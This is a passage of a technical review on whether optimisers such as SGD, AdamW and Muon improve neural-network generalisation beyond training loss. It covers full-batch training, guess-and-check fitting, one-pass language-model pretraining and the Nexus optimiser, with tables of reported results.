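Experiments that remove the optimiser's influence test its contribution to generalisation more directly than correlations with flatness, which cannot show how large that contribution is. If networks predict well because SGD is biased towards some solutions, then training without that bias should give worse predictions, and training against it should make them worse still. Researchers have tried removing the random batches, removing the gradient, and deliberately steering networks towards bad solutions.

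### Training without random batches

Smith and colleagues found that a penalty on the gradients of individual batches could replace the benefit of large steps, but their runs still used small batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed those too. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step, and compared it with a well-tuned SGD run. They then changed the full-batch training in stages:

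1. They trained for 3,000 steps instead of 300, with a slow warm-up of the step size.
2. They clipped the gradient, which means shortening it whenever its length exceeded 0.25. This prevents sudden jumps in the loss.
3. They divided the images into fixed blocks and added the penalty from the theory of small-batch SGD, treating each block as a batch. They also doubled the step size.

| Training | Steps | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
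|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 0.0353 | 87.36% |
| Full batch, longer, clipped | 3,000 | 0.00173 | 93.85% |
| The same with penalty (blocks of 128) and doubled step size | 3,000 | 0.00161 | 95.54% |
| The same with penalty (blocks of 32) and doubled step size | 3,000 | 0.00158 | 95.68% |

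Most of the original accuracy gap of 20 percentage points between full-batch training and SGD came from poor fitting, since the first full-batch run had a training loss about 300 times SGD's. Longer training and clipping removed the difference in training loss, but full-batch training was still 1.85 points less accurate. This is one of the better matched-loss comparisons on a realistic network, although it measures accuracy and not population loss. Weight decay does not simply explain the remaining gap, because the clipped full-batch run had the lower loss even with the weight-decay term included (0.017, against 0.098 for SGD). The two runs also differed in step size and number of steps, so the comparison does not show that SGD's noise caused the gap.

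The penalty closed the gap only when combined with larger steps. At the original step size, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85 to 94.70 per cent with blocks of 128, and to 94.97 per cent with blocks of 32. Doubling the step size without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75 per cent. The penalty's strength is proportional to the step size, so doubling the step size also doubled the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as we would expect if SGD already behaves as if the penalty were there.

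These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove that noise as well, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training with the penalty then reached 95.11 per cent accuracy in a single run, compared with 95.20 per cent for SGD on the same images. This method also did slightly better than SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, and slightly worse on a VGG network.

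For these image networks, an explicit penalty can therefore replace random batches, but it does not replace the optimiser. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps still influences which solution is found, for example by limiting its curvature. The result also depends on details of the steps, as accuracy was 91.08 per cent with the penalty but no clipping. The method needs ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, plus extra gradients for the penalty. The proof by Amir and colleagues that regularisation does not help gradient descent does not contradict this result, because it concerns a worst-case convex problem and a different penalty.

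Adding simple noise back to full-batch training does not reproduce SGD's advantage. In Geiping and colleagues' short full-batch run, accuracy was 75.42 per cent without added noise, 61.41 per cent with random noise added to the gradient, and only 79.25 per cent with noise proportional to the gradient.

Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) report in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* that the source of the noise matters too. SGD's gradient is noisy partly because each batch contains only some of the images, and partly because each image appears in one randomly altered version. Putting several versions of each image in the batch reduces the second kind of noise. With 256 different images per batch on ImageNet, eight versions of each gave a best accuracy of 78.4 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for one version.

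Fort and colleagues also kept the batch at 4,096 images, so a batch with eight versions of each image held only 512 different images. This reduces the noise from altering images but increases the noise from choosing them. Accuracy rose from 77.3 to 78.6 per cent, with a quarter as many epochs. In experiments of this kind, using many versions raised test accuracy but slowed convergence on the training set. They concluded that noise from choosing images helps generalisation and noise from altering them harms it, though the fixed-size experiment changes both at once.

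Pascanu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an explicit "gradient-agnostic term" cannot easily replace the optimiser's regularising effect. The full-batch result is consistent with this claim because the penalty that worked there is computed from gradients. The clipped run already included an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, and the gap of 1.85 points remained. Together, the two findings suggest that a replacement for SGD's noise has to take account of how the gradients differ between groups of examples.

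### Perfect fits that predict badly

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) credits Zhang and colleagues (2017) with showing that networks trained with SGD can fit random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly. This rules out the explanations that networks generalise because they are too limited to memorise, or because SGD can reach only solutions that generalise. Any guarantee that depends only on the network and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, where the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 points, so it cannot promise a smaller gap for the true labels. But random labels reveal little about whether one optimiser is better than another, because no solution predicts them better than chance, and so a preference for solutions that generalise would make no difference.

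Networks can also fit correct labels perfectly and still generalise poorly. Damian and colleagues had two networks that fit CIFAR-10 perfectly, but the one that had first memorised random labels generalised far worse. A bad starting point can therefore lead to a much worse solution with the same training accuracy. Training with label noise later restored the network's generalisation, which fitting the true labels alone had not done.

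The existence of bad solutions does not show how easy they are to find by chance. If most global minima of a large network overfit badly, as Neyshabur and colleagues held, something must steer training away from them, and the optimiser is the obvious candidate.

### Fitting a network by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this by training networks without gradients. Their method, guess and check, draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. Each draw is independent of the last, so the chance of finding a particular solution depends only on how likely a random draw is to land on it.

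The tasks had to be tiny because a random network is unlikely to fit many examples. If its answers were like coin tosses, about one draw in 65,000 would fit 16 examples with two classes, and one in 4.3 billion would fit 32. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues describe using LeNet, an early convolutional network, with just over 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes from either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, given between 2 and 32 training examples. The network was large enough to classify every training example correctly and still get 10,000 test examples wrong.

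Guess and check nevertheless had test accuracy close to SGD's, and did much better than a linear model on the digits. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis, according to which solutions that generalise well fill much more of the space of weights than those that don't, so even a blind search usually finds a good one. On this view, the optimiser adds little to what the architecture already provides. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) had drawn a similar conclusion after finding that networks generalised far better than a linear model under virtually any optimiser, although results did differ between optimisers.

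The claim that guessing matches SGD depends heavily on how one compares them. Multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by the same positive number changes the cross-entropy loss but not the predicted classes. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided out the size of the weights before computing the loss, and compared only networks with similar values of this normalised loss. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because guessing mostly finds solutions with a higher normalised loss.

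### Separating the optimiser from the architecture

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found that SGD had started from unsuitable weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce very large outputs. Once the output for the correct class exceeds the other by 20, for example, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 0.5 when the difference is close to zero. SGD then barely changes the weights, even if the boundary between the classes runs close to some of the training examples.

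Researchers trained 2,000 LeNets by each method to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, using 16 training examples. All the networks they kept had zero training error.

| Starting weights | SGD | Guess and check |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Standard (Kaiming) scale | 96.3% | About the same as above |

The figures are average test accuracies. The scale doesn't affect guess and check because rescaling a layer never changes which class the network predicts. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks, test accuracy rose in almost every case, although those networks already fitted every training example.

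The rescaling argument also makes this a comparison at equal training loss. Suppose a guessed network has a higher loss than a network trained with SGD. Multiplying its last layer by an increasing factor lowers its loss towards zero without changing its predicted classes, so some factor makes the two losses equal. The difference of 13.5 percentage points therefore remains at equal cross-entropy, which makes equal training loss a very weak condition for classifiers like these.

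SGD does fit the training data better when measured by a normalised loss, which is a stricter comparison. It keeps pushing the class boundary away from the training examples after training error reaches zero, which enlarges the margin. Part of its advantage thus comes from further optimisation that the raw loss does not reflect. But a better fit does not seem to explain all of the advantage. After a single epoch from standard starting weights, SGD's normalised losses were comparable to those of guess and check, and its test accuracy at a given normalised loss was still higher.

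The results count against both opposing views. On this task, an average guess that fits the training data is right 82.8 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent expected from chance. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all perfect fits are bad, at least if "nearly all" is measured by volume. But SGD finds much better solutions than the average one, so its solutions must occupy a small part of the volume.

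Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the network to see which effects came from the optimiser. They used LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with pairs of classes from both image sets.

- **Width.** Widening the network improved SGD's test accuracy but left that of guess and check about the same. The probability that a random network fitted the training data did not change either. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD.
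- **Depth.** Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Random deep networks also fitted the data less often. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture.

Chiang and colleagues reported that guessed networks improve with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced this when they compared networks at equal values of Chiang and colleagues' normalised loss. They found the opposite when they used a different normalisation, based on how sharply the output responds to changes in the image. Peleg and Hein rely on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

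### How far the results extend to larger problems

Fitting sixteen images of two digits is very different from ordinary training. Guess and check can't be run on all of CIFAR-10, because the chance of random answers fitting 50,000 images in ten classes is one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Many very different solutions can also fit a small number of examples, so the choice between them may matter more than it would with plenty of data. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and suspect that with enough data deeper networks would do better under guess and check too.

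Theory can cover cases that can't be studied by sampling. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) studied a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings within fixed limits that fit the training data. They proved that it generalises if a much smaller network can explain the data.

This is because a small network fits inside a large one in a great many ways. Suppose 10 units per layer are enough, and the large network has 1,000. The extra units do no harm as long as their connections to the 10 useful ones are close to zero, and their other weights can take almost any value. Only about 10 × 1,000 of the million weights between two layers, or 1 per cent, need particular values. A solution that needs particular values for many more of its weights takes up a far smaller volume of weight space.

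If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new example is at most of order

wdWD/n

for n examples, ignoring logarithms. "Wrong" means off by more than a chosen tolerance. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 5, the numerator is 100,000, while the large network has about four million weights. The guarantee can therefore become useful with far fewer examples than weights, though still with far more than 16.

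The result is also an upper limit, so it does not show that random selection predicts as well as SGD. The limit becomes weaker as the network gets wider and as more labels are wrong. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted, the limit is of order Wε under suitable conditions, where W is the network's width. At a width of 1,000, that is uninformative unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Madhow and Wang describe the learner as infeasible to run.

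*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses guess and check for matrix factorisation. The model is simpler than a neural network, a product of matrices, as in Singh's experiment with nine optimisers. Guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and gradient descent is provably better in some cases. But guessing improves with depth, whereas Peleg and Hein found the opposite for small image networks. The architecture's effect evidently depends on the problem, so we can't safely assume that either result holds for large networks.

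For somewhat larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used gradient-free methods that search step by step. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries small random changes to the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. Chiang and colleagues accept that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because a local search can itself favour some solutions over others.

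Some gradient-free methods are still biased towards flat minima. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) studies methods that estimate the slope by measuring the loss at randomly shifted weights. In effect, they minimise the average loss around the current weights, which for small shifts is approximately the training loss plus a penalty on average-case sharpness. Removing the gradient therefore does not always remove the optimiser's influence. Only the blind guessing experiments clearly remove it, and they are limited to a few dozen examples.

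## Training on data seen only once

The guessing experiments used a few dozen examples. A large language model, by contrast, may train on trillions of tokens and use each only once, which leaves an optimiser little or no generalisation gap to narrow.

### The running training loss

Suppose the weights are wₜ just before step t, and the optimiser then draws a fresh batch Bₜ. The weights depend only on earlier batches, so Bₜ is as new to the network as validation data. For any given wₜ,

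expected loss of wₜ on Bₜ = F(wₜ)

where F is the population loss. Training software usually logs this loss before updating the weights, so the logged value is an unbiased estimate of population loss. It is also a precise one when batches are large. If losses on single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 3, the average over a million tokens would typically be off by about 0.003.

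In one-pass training, if one optimiser has a lower validation loss than another at some step, and the validation data come from the same source as the training data, its running training loss must also be lower, apart from noise. An optimiser therefore cannot improve generalisation, as measured by validation loss, without lowering training loss.

The identity fails if the corpus contains many duplicates, or if dropout alters the logged loss. It covers averaged weights, as in SWA, only if someone also measures their loss on fresh batches. The running loss also differs from the training loss defined at the start, which is the finished network's loss on all the examples it trained on. That training loss could be lower than the population loss if the network has memorised old examples, or higher, as in the convex construction of Koren and colleagues.

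Optimisers can still differ greatly in how fast they lower the population loss, and even a penalty such as weight decay can help. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found that a little weight decay lowered test loss for a network trained on fresh images. Because there was no gap between training and test loss to narrow, the decay must have helped the optimisation itself. The identity between training and population loss also doesn't determine performance on other tasks. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, beyond a certain amount of pretraining data, AdamW models fine-tune better than Muon models that had lower pretraining loss.

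### Comparing reused data with fresh data

Learning from fresh data may also explain much of what happens when data repeat. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared two runs with the same network, optimiser, schedule and number of steps. One run reuses a limited training set, and the other gets new examples at every step. This gives a different way to split test error:

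test error with reused data = test error with fresh data + bootstrap error

The bootstrap error is the difference between the two runs. If it is small, a network's test error depends mainly on how fast it learns from fresh data.

CIFAR-10 has too few images for this comparison, so Nakkiran and colleagues made CIFAR-5m. They generated six million similar images with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5 per cent accurate. The first run used 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs, and the second used five million images once each. They measured soft error, one minus the probability that the network assigns to the right label, and stopped both runs if training error in the first fell to 1 per cent.

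The two runs had similar soft error on test images for a ResNet, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, although the gap between training and test error could be large. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, the two runs' errors were often within three percentage points of each other. They were also similar at three step sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, and in experiments with Adam. In another comparison, a convolutional network and a fully connected one both fitted the 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network predicted new images much better. It also learned much faster from fresh data.

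Under this claim, optimisers with equal training error can still differ in test error. In their slides on the work, Nakkiran and colleagues say that the final test error is approximately the error a run on fresh data reaches in the number of steps needed to fit the limited training set. Suppose two optimisers learn equally fast from fresh data, both reaching an error of 0.20 after 10,000 steps and 0.15 after 20,000. If the first needs 10,000 steps to fit the limited training set and the second needs 20,000, their test errors should be about 0.20 and 0.15. An optimiser should therefore learn quickly from fresh data but not fit a limited sample too quickly. By contrast, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues gives the better guarantee to the run with fewer steps.

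Two optimisers would clearly contradict this prediction if they had the same error when trained on fresh data up to their respective stopping times, but very different test errors when trained on reused data. Most published comparisons vary the architecture, so they are only a weak test of the prediction for optimisers.

The bootstrap error is known to be large in some cases. Nakkiran and colleagues give an example of linear regression with 1,000 input variables and 20 training examples, where training on fresh data leads to much better predictions than reusing the same 20 examples. They also found larger bootstrap errors with small training sets and without data augmentation, and they expect the claim that the error is small to fail when test error rises and then falls again during training.

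The claim concerns soft error, not population loss, which is a more serious limitation for the question here. For a ResNet-18, the test losses of the two runs diverged drastically while their soft errors stayed close. The network that reused data kept becoming more confident, which raises the cross-entropy of each wrong answer.

### How much the noise in SGD matters

In several of the earlier theories, noise from small batches steers SGD towards better solutions. Vyas and colleagues tested whether it still does so when the model sees each example only once. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a larger convolutional network on ImageNet, and the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2-small on C4, a corpus of web text. ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so they approximated one with ten epochs of augmented data.

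With reused data, larger batches lowered the loss faster at first but often levelled off at a higher test loss than smaller ones. Small batches lost this advantage on fresh data, where larger batches were consistently better after the same number of steps, though they also used more data in those steps. When Vyas and colleagues compared runs on CIFAR-5m by the number of images used, smaller batches did better because they allow more updates. Small batches therefore save computation on fresh data but do not lead to better solutions.

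Noise could make fresh-data training worse by sending SGD to a different and worse region, or by making it follow the same route less efficiently. To tell these apart, Vyas and colleagues trained the language model with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 60 per cent of the run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed a time-shifted version of the curve for a model trained with 512 throughout. When they reduced the batch size instead, the loss rose and followed the curve of the noisier, small-batch run.

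They also compared the models' predictions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.1. Soon after the switch to larger batches, the distance between the switched model and a model trained with large batches was nearly the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different random seeds. Both comparisons were made at equal loss. The early noise therefore had almost no lasting effect on the model's predictions, although the weights could still differ.

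This result limits what theories of hidden penalties can explain. Smith and colleagues' calculation describes SGD within a single epoch, so in principle its penalty is also present in one-pass training. Either the penalty is too weak to matter there, or its effect disappears once the noise falls. But Vyas and colleagues varied only batch size, so their result does not show that step size or the choice between Adam and Muon is equally unimportant.

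Vyas and colleagues found that the curves for reused data followed those for fresh data through most of training. However, the batch size that learns faster from fresh data ends with the higher test loss when data is reused. This need not contradict the deep bootstrap, because larger batches probably also fit the limited training set in fewer steps, which would leave the network less time to improve.

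### Benchmarks of pretraining optimisers

If the running training loss tracks population loss, a pretraining optimiser is better when it reaches a given loss with less data or computation. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers this way on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined speed-up as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needs. At a speed-up of 1.4, AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach the loss the other optimiser reaches with 10 billion.

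Earlier papers claimed speed-ups over AdamW, some of them twofold or more. Wen and colleagues attribute much of this to poor tuning of AdamW, since changing only the step size in a widely used recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. They tuned every optimiser one setting at a time until no change helped. The best speed-up was then about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters, roughly 1.3 times at 300 and 520 million, and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

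The fastest optimisers were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each entry separately. SOAP combines Adam with an older matrix method called Shampoo. Muon was best with up to about 80 tokens per parameter, and SOAP and Kron overtook it at about 160. Rankings could reverse late in training as the step size decayed, so stopping a comparison early can give the wrong ranking.

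The size of the advantage differs across other benchmarks. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models and found that rankings changed with batch size and training length. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW, did best. Wen and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement arises because Semenov and colleagues' most extensively tuned experiments used smaller batches, where averaging out noise matters more. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) estimates a larger advantage for Muon, with AdamW needing 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens over most training lengths.

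Validation losses from two other papers show that the absolute differences are small. The first three rows come from *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) and the last two from *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026).

| Model | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.305 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.983 |
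| 760 million parameters | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.791 |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 24 billion tokens | 2.943 | 2.895 | – |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 193 billion tokens | 2.801 | 2.738 | – |

A small difference in loss can equal the gain from much more data. Going from 24 to 193 billion tokens lowered AdamW's loss by 0.142, or about 0.047 per doubling. Early doublings help more than later ones, so Muon's lead of 0.048 at 24 billion tokens is probably equivalent to training AdamW on a little less than twice the data. That is far more than the 1.1-times speed-up that Wen and colleagues found at the same model size with the same data mixture. Differences in how well AdamW was tuned may explain part of the gap.

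Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Later results suggest this was too pessimistic. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that SOAP and Muon consistently outperformed AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. They also maintained model quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW did not.

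An optimiser that needs fewer tokens does not always need less time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained two small language models on less than one pass of their data. Muon's test loss was 4.8 per cent lower than AdamW's on one model and 7.0 per cent lower on the other after the same amount of data, but AdamW's was lower after the same training time. A basic implementation of Muon's update took more than half of the training time on these models. Wen and colleagues put the overhead of a good implementation below 10 per cent.

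None of this suggests that some pretraining optimisers generalise better than expected from their training loss. Wen and colleagues found that training and evaluation loss followed roughly the same trend for all their optimisers. Their finding goes slightly beyond the one-pass identity because they evaluated on C4, which was not in their training mixture.

The optimiser also seems to have little effect on which text a model predicts well. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, validation losses matched closely across optimisers, whereas changing the source of the training data altered which batches of text were harder. Averages over batches could still hide differences on single tokens.

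Flatness can differ without any such benefit. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models fine-tuned for one epoch had almost the same loss curves under AdamW and Muon, each at its best step size. But Muon's solutions were flatter on every dataset, with a curvature trace 1.2 to 2.8 times smaller.

### When the data have to repeat

One-pass training may become less common. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, expect developers to use several epochs because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, also study pretraining for many epochs on a fixed corpus. Once text repeats, the running training loss no longer estimates population loss, which reopens the question of whether an optimiser can improve generalisation without lowering training loss.

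So far the best-documented gains on repeated text come from explicit regularisation and combining models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that adding epochs or parameters eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was 30 times the usual value. With all their changes, including averaging the predictions of several models, training on 200 million tokens gave results that the baseline would need about five times as much data to match. Xu and colleagues added a second loss that trains the model on text with random tokens hidden, and estimated that this helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a regularising effect from altering the text at random each time it recurs.

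Several comparisons of optimisers on repeated data also favour Muon, but held-out loss alone cannot show why. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), the final loss after 1,024 epochs was 18 per cent lower with Muon and SOAP than with AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, and Muon's test loss was 11.5 per cent lower than AdamW's. On a version of the dataset with only four images in some classes, it was 26 per cent lower. Muon may have achieved both results simply by fitting the training images better.

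There is little sign of a generalisation gain beyond a better fit to the training data in comparisons that report both training and test results. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with Muon and with SGD with momentum. Muon was ahead until the step size fell at epoch 80, but the two then reached virtually the same training loss and the same test accuracy, about 91.5 per cent. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a variant of Muon had a validation accuracy of 94 per cent, against 92 per cent for SGD and Adam. The average generalisation gap was between 0.04 and 0.08 for every optimiser, so a better fit to the training data could account for most of the variant's lead, though the gaps may still differ somewhat within that range.

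Fitting faster can also harm generalisation when data are scarce. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared Muon, AdamW and SGD on a mixture of clean and randomly corrupted data. Muon had the lowest training loss, but it memorised more of the corrupted data, did so earlier, and learned less of the clean data. The paper suggests this is why Muon did worse when fine-tuning models on small sets of reasoning problems. Muon's updates change a weight matrix in all directions at once, which may make it easier to store individual examples. If so, Muon's speed would help on fresh text but could hurt on text that repeats many times, as the deep bootstrap would predict for an optimiser that fits a limited sample too quickly.

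The clearest sign that an optimiser setting can help on repeated text comes from batch size. When Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small repeatedly on about 100 million tokens, smaller batches reached a lower best loss on new text. They did not compare the runs at equal training loss, so we don't know how much of the improvement, if any, came from something other than a better fit to the training data. A direct test would be to train AdamW, Muon and SOAP for many epochs on the same text, tune weight decay separately for each, and compare their validation losses at equal training loss.

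## Language models with equal pretraining loss and different later performance

When a model sees each example once, an optimiser cannot lower validation loss without also lowering the running training loss. But two models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they solve problems or perform after fine-tuning on a narrower task, and people usually want a language model for these uses rather than just for predicting more text of the same kind.

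Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used artificial text to show that language models with equal pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. They generated the text from known random processes, such as a probabilistic grammar, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, which was 3.196 for the grammar. They could also generate as much text as they needed, which ruled out overfitting. Each model learned to fill in a hidden token in a sentence. They then usually froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its internal features, for example to identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure.

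They found three ways to change accuracy on these later tasks while the pretraining loss stayed almost the same:

- **Longer training.** Accuracy kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off.
- **A larger model.** Accuracy rose by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the kind of text.
- **A different training procedure.** They added an objective designed to spoil later performance without harming the predictions of hidden tokens.

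| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose only features are the correct probabilities for the hidden token. It has the best possible pretraining loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks, so useful features must contain more information than perfect prediction requires.

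This is strong evidence that pretraining loss does not determine later performance. It is weaker evidence about the choice of optimiser, because Liu and colleagues trained every model with AdamW and had to add an adversarial objective to produce the model that performed worse later.

### Flatness without a generalisation gap

Liu and colleagues also found that flatter models did better on later tasks. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had 55.7 per cent accuracy and a Hessian trace of 8.0, compared with 50.2 per cent and 19.3 for the spoiled model. The trace also fell with longer training and with larger models.

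Liu and colleagues explain the difference in later performance with the same drift towards flatter solutions that label noise causes in SGD. In language modelling, the noise arises without artificial label errors, because text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. Suppose the next token is A or B with equal probability. A perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5, so the gradient with respect to the logit for A is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which token appears. The variance of this gradient is 0.25, which is also the curvature of the loss. Liu and colleagues use the general form of this equality to prove that SGD with very small steps, started at a minimum, drifts towards minima with a smaller Hessian trace.

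There is almost no generalisation gap to narrow, so this implicit regularisation selects among minima of the population loss. But the theorem covers SGD, and the experiments used AdamW.

Liu and colleagues also prove that flatness leads to useful features in one artificial language of matching brackets. The flattest solution counts opening and closing brackets, and this count transfers to a new task. Sharper solutions fit the pretraining task with random features. The flat networks described earlier, which memorise their training data, show that such a result cannot hold for every network. Liu and colleagues note that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text is not yet computationally feasible.

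### Nexus

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimiser designed to improve later performance at the same pretraining loss on real text. Pretraining data come from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and training minimises the average of their losses. The weights with the lowest average loss may be far from the best weights for any single source. Chen and colleagues call this an average-type minimiser. At an intersection-type minimiser, the best weights for the different sources lie close together.

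A model with one weight shows why this could matter for new tasks. Suppose training uses two sources, and each source's loss is half the squared distance from its own best weight. In basin A, each source's best weight is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Training ends halfway between the two sources' best weights:

- If they are the same, the training loss is 0, and a new source has a loss of 0 or 2.
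- If they differ, the training loss is 0.5, and so is the loss on a new source.

In basin A, the average training loss is 0.25 and the average loss on a new source is 0.75. In basin B, every source has the same best weight, but each source's loss at that weight is 0.25 instead of 0. The training loss is therefore 0.25, as in basin A, but the loss on a new source is also 0.25.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for quadratic losses like these,

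expected loss on a new task = expected training loss + aσ²/K

where a is the curvature, σ² is the variance of the sources' best weights, and K is the number of sources. In basin A, this gap is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. With 50 sources it would be only 0.02. The theorem also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training sources, which a maths test may not.

Finding each source's best weights during training would take far too much computation. Nexus instead encourages the gradients of different batches to point in similar directions:

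1. Copy the current weights.
2. In the inner loop, take a small step with the copy on each of several batches in turn, dividing each gradient by its length first.
3. Measure how far the copy has moved in total.
4. In the outer loop, give this displacement to AdamW in place of the usual gradient, update the real weights, and start again with a new copy.

The inner loop works because each gradient after the first is computed at weights that earlier batches have moved. Smith and colleagues calculated that, over two batches of SGD, this effect adds (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) to the weights. That term is η²/2 times the gradient of g₁·g₂, so it moves the weights towards places where the two batches' gradients agree. Dividing the gradients by their lengths turns g₁·g₂ into their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Nexus computes no more gradients than ordinary training, but it needs memory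 for the copy.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 0.8 percentage points for the smallest model and 3.2 points for the largest. The table gives the largest model's results, first with AdamW and then with AdamW plus Nexus. Out-of-distribution loss is measured on a separate in-house collection of text, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

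| Training run | Pretraining loss | Out-of-distribution loss | GSM8K accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1.606 / 1.602 | 1.302 / 1.290 | 44% / 59% | 37.1% / 40.3% |
| Twice as many tokens | 1.591 / 1.588 | 1.293 / 1.281 | 54% / 62% | 38.0% / 41.7% |
| Cosine schedule, which lowers the step size gradually | 1.526 / 1.528 | 1.255 / 1.250 | 60% / 59% | 41.0% / 43.4% |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K is the most striking result but also one of the least stable, since it disappeared under the cosine schedule. The average loss on the benchmarks fell more consistently, by about 0.03 in all three comparisons, even when the pretraining loss with Nexus was slightly higher. This is good evidence that changing the optimiser can improve performance on new tasks at practically equal pretraining loss.

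The evidence that Nexus works by bringing the sources' best weights closer together is less convincing. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models on each benchmark to find the nearest good weights. For GSM8K, the distance from the pretrained weights was 3.33 with Nexus and 3.42 with AdamW. For the other tasks, the distances differed by less than 1 per cent. The similarity between the pretraining gradient and the GSM8K gradient was lower with Nexus, although GSM8K had the largest gain in accuracy.

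Chen and colleagues also compared AdamW with Muon. Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised average benchmark accuracy by 2.3 points. When they plotted benchmark loss against pretraining loss throughout training, the curves for the two optimisers almost completely overlapped, so Muon had no advantage on later tasks at a given pretraining loss. Nexus achieved lower benchmark loss at the same pretraining loss, but combining it with Muon gave worse results than combining it with AdamW.

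### Flatter models forget less

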